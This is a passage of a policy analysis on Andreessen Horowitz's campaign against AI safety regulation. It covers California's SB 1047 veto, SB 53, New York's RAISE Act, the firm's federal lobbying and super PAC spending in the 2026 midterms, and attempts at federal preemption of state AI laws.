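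The original developer would have had all the duties. Its safety plan would have had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The developer would not have needed the power to switch off the startup's copy. If it had broken the rules and this had led to harm, it would have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for later ones, plus any damages.

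The bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so read literally, it excluded the startup's copy. This looks like a drafting mistake. The exclusion would have done little to protect the original developer, because the bill also counted harms that the original model itself had "materially enabled".

SB 1047 would have burdened startups indirectly if it had led a developer to sell access to its model instead of publishing it. The bill would have voided license terms that passed the developer's liability on to a startup. This protected the startup but removed one way for the developer to feel safe about publishing. A startup that could not spend $200 million on a replacement would have had to either pay for a model it could not freely modify or build on a weaker one. The AI Alliance, an industry group that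 favors open development, made this argument when it warned that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models.

How likely this was depends on how much legal risk open release added. If it raised the chance of a first penalty by one in a thousand, the expected penalty would be at most $20,000, since the maximum was $20 million. With $500 million in damages, the expected cost would rise by another $500,000, but a developer already faced much of that risk under negligence law. These sums are small compared with a $200 million model. Cautious lawyers might still have advised against release, especially since nobody knew how a court would apply "reasonable care" to weights that anyone can modify. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

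The risk would have been greatest for models that showed dangerous capabilities in testing, since the bill gave developers little reason to withhold a harmless model. A startup would have taken a loss by withholding a dangerous model, but the bill was meant to keep such models from the public.

### The veto

The bill passed the legislature despite the campaign. The Assembly approved it 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate approved it 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

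In his message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This second objection resembles the firm's preference for regulating use, but a law that met the first would reach more small companies. Newsom mentioned innovation but neither startups nor open-weight models. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might well be justified.

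Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, credited the firm with a "winning crusade" against the bill and called Casado, a general partner, a particularly forceful opponent. In *SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story* (2024), the blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, described the firm's campaign as the most public and confrontational. But it said the bill had other powerful opponents, one of which might have had more political influence than the firm.

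Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Some of Newsom's fellow Democrats in Congress opposed it too, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. The committee's Democrats told the Assembly's speaker that the standards and tests needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar complaint in August, but the committee had held fifteen hearings with a major focus on AI risks since 2019 and could have reached that view independently.

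Lovely describes how Pelosi cited other members of Congress and Li, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi. Andreessen Horowitz may have had more effect through this kind of indirect influence than through its own letters. The firm probably helped turn a bill that had passed the Senate almost unopposed into a national controversy, but there is no public evidence that Newsom would have signed it without the firm's involvement.

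The list of opponents also weakens Midha's claim that the bill was "blatant regulatory capture", because most of the large companies that were supposed to benefit did not want it. Their opposition does not prove that the bill was fair to small companies, since a large company can dislike a rule that would hurt its rivals even more, but it does make a plot by the incumbents hard to believe.

### The laws that passed

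After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Wiener used its June 2025 report to write a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The threshold of 10^26 operations remained, but a revenue test replaced the $100 million training-cost test. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each model. Those with less revenue need to publish only a high-level transparency report. SB 53 does not require outside audits or a shutdown switch, and it drops SB 1047's penalties tied to training costs.

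The revenue test addresses much of the firm's complaint about thresholds, because a new company that trains a very large model has lighter duties until it has large sales. But SB 53 is less clear than SB 1047 was about the startup in the example. It adds the computing power a developer uses for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, and sets no separate minimum for fine-tuning. On a strict reading, the startup might have to publish a transparency report, a small direct burden that SB 1047 would not have imposed.

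The firm remained opposed. According to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, a 2025 interview article, it published a blog post suggesting that some California bills might violate constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. That same September, Perault told a16z's podcast audience that disclosure rules based on computing thresholds would be very hard on startups with few resources. He was not reassured by promises that a rule would reach only three or five companies, because the firm wants many more than that at the frontier. His objection is fair against a rule that keeps newcomers out, but publishing a safety report is a minor expense for a company that can afford 10^26 operations.

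New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The firm's opposition was visible mainly in election spending against the act's author, Alex Bores, by Leading the Future, the super PAC network the firm helps fund.

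There is not yet good evidence of how much SB 53 or the RAISE Act burdens startups. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of its burden on them that year. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The nearest figure is the one day of work that Buchanan reported for Biden's test-sharing rule, but it came from large developers and is a poor guide to the burden on a small company. The laws could also burden startups indirectly if the developers they cover released fewer open-weight models or released them later. Such a change would be hard to attribute to the laws, since those developers also have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

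## Lobbying, election money and results in Washington

California and New York enacted AI safety laws that the firm had opposed, though both laws are narrower than their sponsors first proposed. Congress could override them, and the firm has built a large political operation in Washington to persuade it to do so.

### What the lobbying reports show

Organizations that lobby the federal government must file a report every quarter. The official form, *Lobbying Report* (2026), requires them to disclose either income or expenses. A lobbying company reports the fees it received from a client, while a business with its own lobbyists reports what it spent, normally including fees to outside lobbyists. Adding the two figures therefore counts some money twice. The reports list the lobbyists, the issues, and the chambers and agencies they contacted, but not the officials they spoke to or what they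 asked for.

Campaign donations, most publicity work and state lobbying are also missing. In California, the firm has paid one lobbying company $360,000 since 2025, partly to oppose SB 53, according to the Revolving Door Project. A founder who occasionally phones the president does not have to register, because the law counts someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for a client.

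Andreessen Horowitz spent $950,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, the year it first registered, and $1.8 million in 2024, according to American Bazaar. By September 2025 it had reported $1.49 million for that year. The National Venture Capital Association, which represents the whole industry, had reported $1.40 million, General Catalyst $500,000 and Sequoia $120,000. *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026), a Bloomberg account of the firm's Washington operation, gives its total for all of 2025 as $3.53 million. More than half of that was in reports made after the September count, and those reports cover a renewed attempt in Congress to block state AI laws.

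In the first quarter of 2026 the firm spent $660,000 on lobbying, a slower pace than in 2025. Anthropic spent $1.6 million that quarter, OpenAI $1 million and Meta $7.1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the second quarter Anthropic's spending rose to $1.97 million and OpenAI's to $1.2 million (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Those two companies and Nvidia together spent 23 percent more in the third quarter (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

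The firm therefore spends heavily on lobbying for a venture investor but modestly for the AI industry. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The firm's whole lobbying budget, which also covered crypto and defense, was less than 3 percent of that. More than 3,500 people lobbied on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. The firm's budget is too small to explain the influence that people in Washington attribute to it.

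### Access to the White House

When top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides consider a move that could affect tech companies' AI plans, their first outside call is regularly to Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) attributes this to current and former White House and congressional aides. Before joining the firm, McCune worked for the House committees on transportation, rules and financial services, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)*.

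A former White House official went further, telling Birnbaum and Seddiq that the firm could veto virtually any AI proposal. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that only Trump has a veto over government policy, and McCune said that only Trump had made AI policy in this administration. The veto claim comes from one unnamed person, while several people support the claim about the first call, which is also more modest because officials can ask for advice and then ignore it.

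Two former partners took senior government jobs. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner for four years, was a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026, when Sacks said Krishnan would continue as an outside adviser. Scott Kupor, a managing partner for more than 16 years, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment and has little to do with AI rules, so Krishnan's job mattered more to the firm's AI agenda. Sacks, who was then the White House's AI adviser, also met often with the firm's policy staff. Birnbaum and Seddiq reported that congressional aides were more willing to deal with the firm's lobbyists because of its reputation for being close to Sacks and Krishnan.

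Andreessen himself often spoke to Trump by phone about technology policy, and he sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The firm has also courted moderate Democrats, some of whom invited Andreessen to a policy conference in spring 2025.

The firm has used its position to take a harder line against AI regulation than some of the largest companies. Birnbaum and Seddiq report that Microsoft and Amazon told lawmakers they were willing to compromise on federal AI standards, while the firm rejected any proposal that would put significant new rules on development. Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal and policy officer, defended this by citing, as the firm usually does, the cost of compliance for small companies.

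An account from Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, casts doubt on Andreessen Horowitz's stated concern for small companies. Bores says he asked the firm how the bill should define a small developer, so that its strictest rules would spare startups. By his account, the firm suggested any company with up to $50 billion in annual revenue from AI products, which he said would exempt practically every company in the world. The signed law set the threshold at $500 million in revenue.

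### From Fairshake to Leading the Future

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The firm's first major super PAC was Fairshake, which focuses on crypto. The firm gave Fairshake and its affiliates $47 million for the 2024 elections and another $47.5 million by July 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. Fairshake supports friendly candidates in both parties and spends heavily against a few opponents, which warns other politicians that it may spend against them too. In 2024 it took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

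Leading the Future applied the same model to AI in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million of the $50.8 million the network raised that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). They gave another $25 million between them in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Their $50 million total is about fourteen times the firm's 2025 lobbying budget. The Revolving Door Project lists $25 million from Andreessen and $50 million from the firm, but those figures probably double-count some of the money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors.

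By May 2026 the firm and its founders had given over $115 million to federal politics, more than George Soros or Elon Musk, according to New York Times figures reported by the Latin Times. About two-fifths of that went to Fairshake, so the total greatly overstates their spending on AI.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger AI rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money go to elections. AI money in the 2026 campaign therefore came from both sides of the debate over regulation.

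Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to The Intercept's reporting as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog's complaint alleges that this violates federal disclosure rules. Super PACs must name the businesses they pay, but if these corporations merely passed the money on, the public would see the corporations' names instead of the final recipients'. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, and the allegation remains unproven.

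### The Bores primary and the November results

The most expensive fight over AI came in June 2026, when Bores sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress from New York City. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat him and Public First about $15 million to support him (Stan, 2026). Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

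Leading the Future had kept Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, out of Congress, but the race is weak evidence of how much its money can influence elections. Bores's side spent nearly twice as much and lost, and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The network may still have shown other state legislators that writing such a law could hurt them politically. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

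The network was more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

Its largest spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts that spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money, including the primary runoff. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent $509,000 on the primary campaign of Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican who lost in November.

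The $250 million in White's title is mostly crypto money. Crypto groups spent about $170 million on the midterms, including $64 million in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Some of the AI super PACs' losses were unrelated to the firm's network. The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future supplied the AI money behind losing Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa and Maine.

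Fairshake defends its record by noting that it backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White answers that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future could offer a better defense of its own spending on safe seats, because helping a certain winner may earn the network a hearing later, though it would not change who sits in Congress. Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of the network's main donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

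In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, but the results do not prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so a candidate supported by an AI super PAC could have lost simply for being a Republican. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had itself spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who lost in November. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is better evidence of public feeling.

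### What the firm wanted and what it got

The firm's main goal in Congress has been to stop states from regulating the development of AI. In 2025 it joined OpenAI and other companies in pushing for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to American Bazaar. The House included the freeze in Trump's tax bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Republican governors, pro-Trump influencers and child safety groups had opposed it.

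By November, Republicans were promoting similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. A senior Republican aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq that McCune was again the first person outside government to get a call. McCune supported the idea and helped coordinate Sacks, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Senator Ted Cruz, but the attempt failed.

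In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The firm helped draft it, according to a source close to the White House, and the order echoes the firm's argument that the Constitution leaves regulation of the national AI market to Congress. The order was a weaker victory than a moratorium would have been, because a president cannot repeal state laws. The agencies have to win in court or put pressure on states in other ways. California's SB 53 still took effect the following month.

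Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. Two congressional aides told Birnbaum and Seddiq early in the year that key Republicans were using the firm's roadmap as a starting point. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements. The draft would give the firm temporary preemption, but its federal rules on development go far beyond what the firm proposed.

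Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and two colleagues (2026) expect differing state laws to survive the change but think it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

| The firm's aim | Result by December 2026 | Who else wanted it | Evidence that the firm made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order | Trump repealed it in January 2025 | Trump and the Republican Party, whose platform promised it | Weak. The founders discussed the promise with Trump, but he had his own reasons to keep it |
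| Moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025, and the defense bill attempt also failed | OpenAI, other tech companies and Republican leaders in Congress | Good evidence of effort, but the effort failed |
| Executive order against state AI laws | Trump signed it in December 2025 | Trump, Sacks and much of the tech industry | The strongest case: reported help with drafting, and a legal argument the firm had promoted |
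| Federal preemption law | Congress has not passed one | Obernolte, Trahan and large tech companies, on varying terms | Mixed. Republicans started from the firm's roadmap, but the bipartisan draft adds rules the firm did not propose |

### The administration's change of course

The White House moved away from the firm's position in 2026. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Then Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a threat to national security. By May 2026 the administration was discussing formal government reviews of new models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (the writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic). The administration also opposed Anthropic's plan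 to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI (one of the firm's investments) agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models.

In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews. Later that month the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to its models going offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The government also delayed OpenAI's latest release.

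The firm could accept some of this, since its own roadmap had called for a federal office to test models for dangerous capabilities, and voluntary reviews are close to that. But under the roadmap, officials could not have held back a release. The founders did not publicly turn against the administration, and the cyber defense plan the firm proposed in November covered protecting infrastructure operators, not controlling who gets a powerful model.

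Andreessen's seat on the president's council fits Masnick's view that the founders wanted access more than any particular AI policy. The firm's $6 million gift to Trump's super PAC in March 2026 is weaker evidence, because it came before the government acted against Anthropic and OpenAI. But the founders probably want particular AI policies as well as access, since someone who only wants access has little reason to refuse compromises that Microsoft and Amazon would accept, or to put $50 million into a network devoted to AI policy.

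When the firm and the White House want the same thing, it is hard to tell whether the firm influenced the outcome. Trump wanted to repeal Biden's order and restrain the states, so he might have done both without the firm. Cases where the firm and powerful Republicans disagreed are better evidence of its influence. Republican governors helped defeat the moratorium despite the firm's lobbying, and the administration took control over some model releases although the firm opposed regulating development. No public evidence shows that the firm has a veto, in the sense that the White House dropped an AI policy it wanted because the firm objected. But the White House could have dropped a proposal after one phone call to McCune without leaving a public trace. The firm's clearest known influence is on the details of the December 2025 order, which Trump already had reasons to sign.
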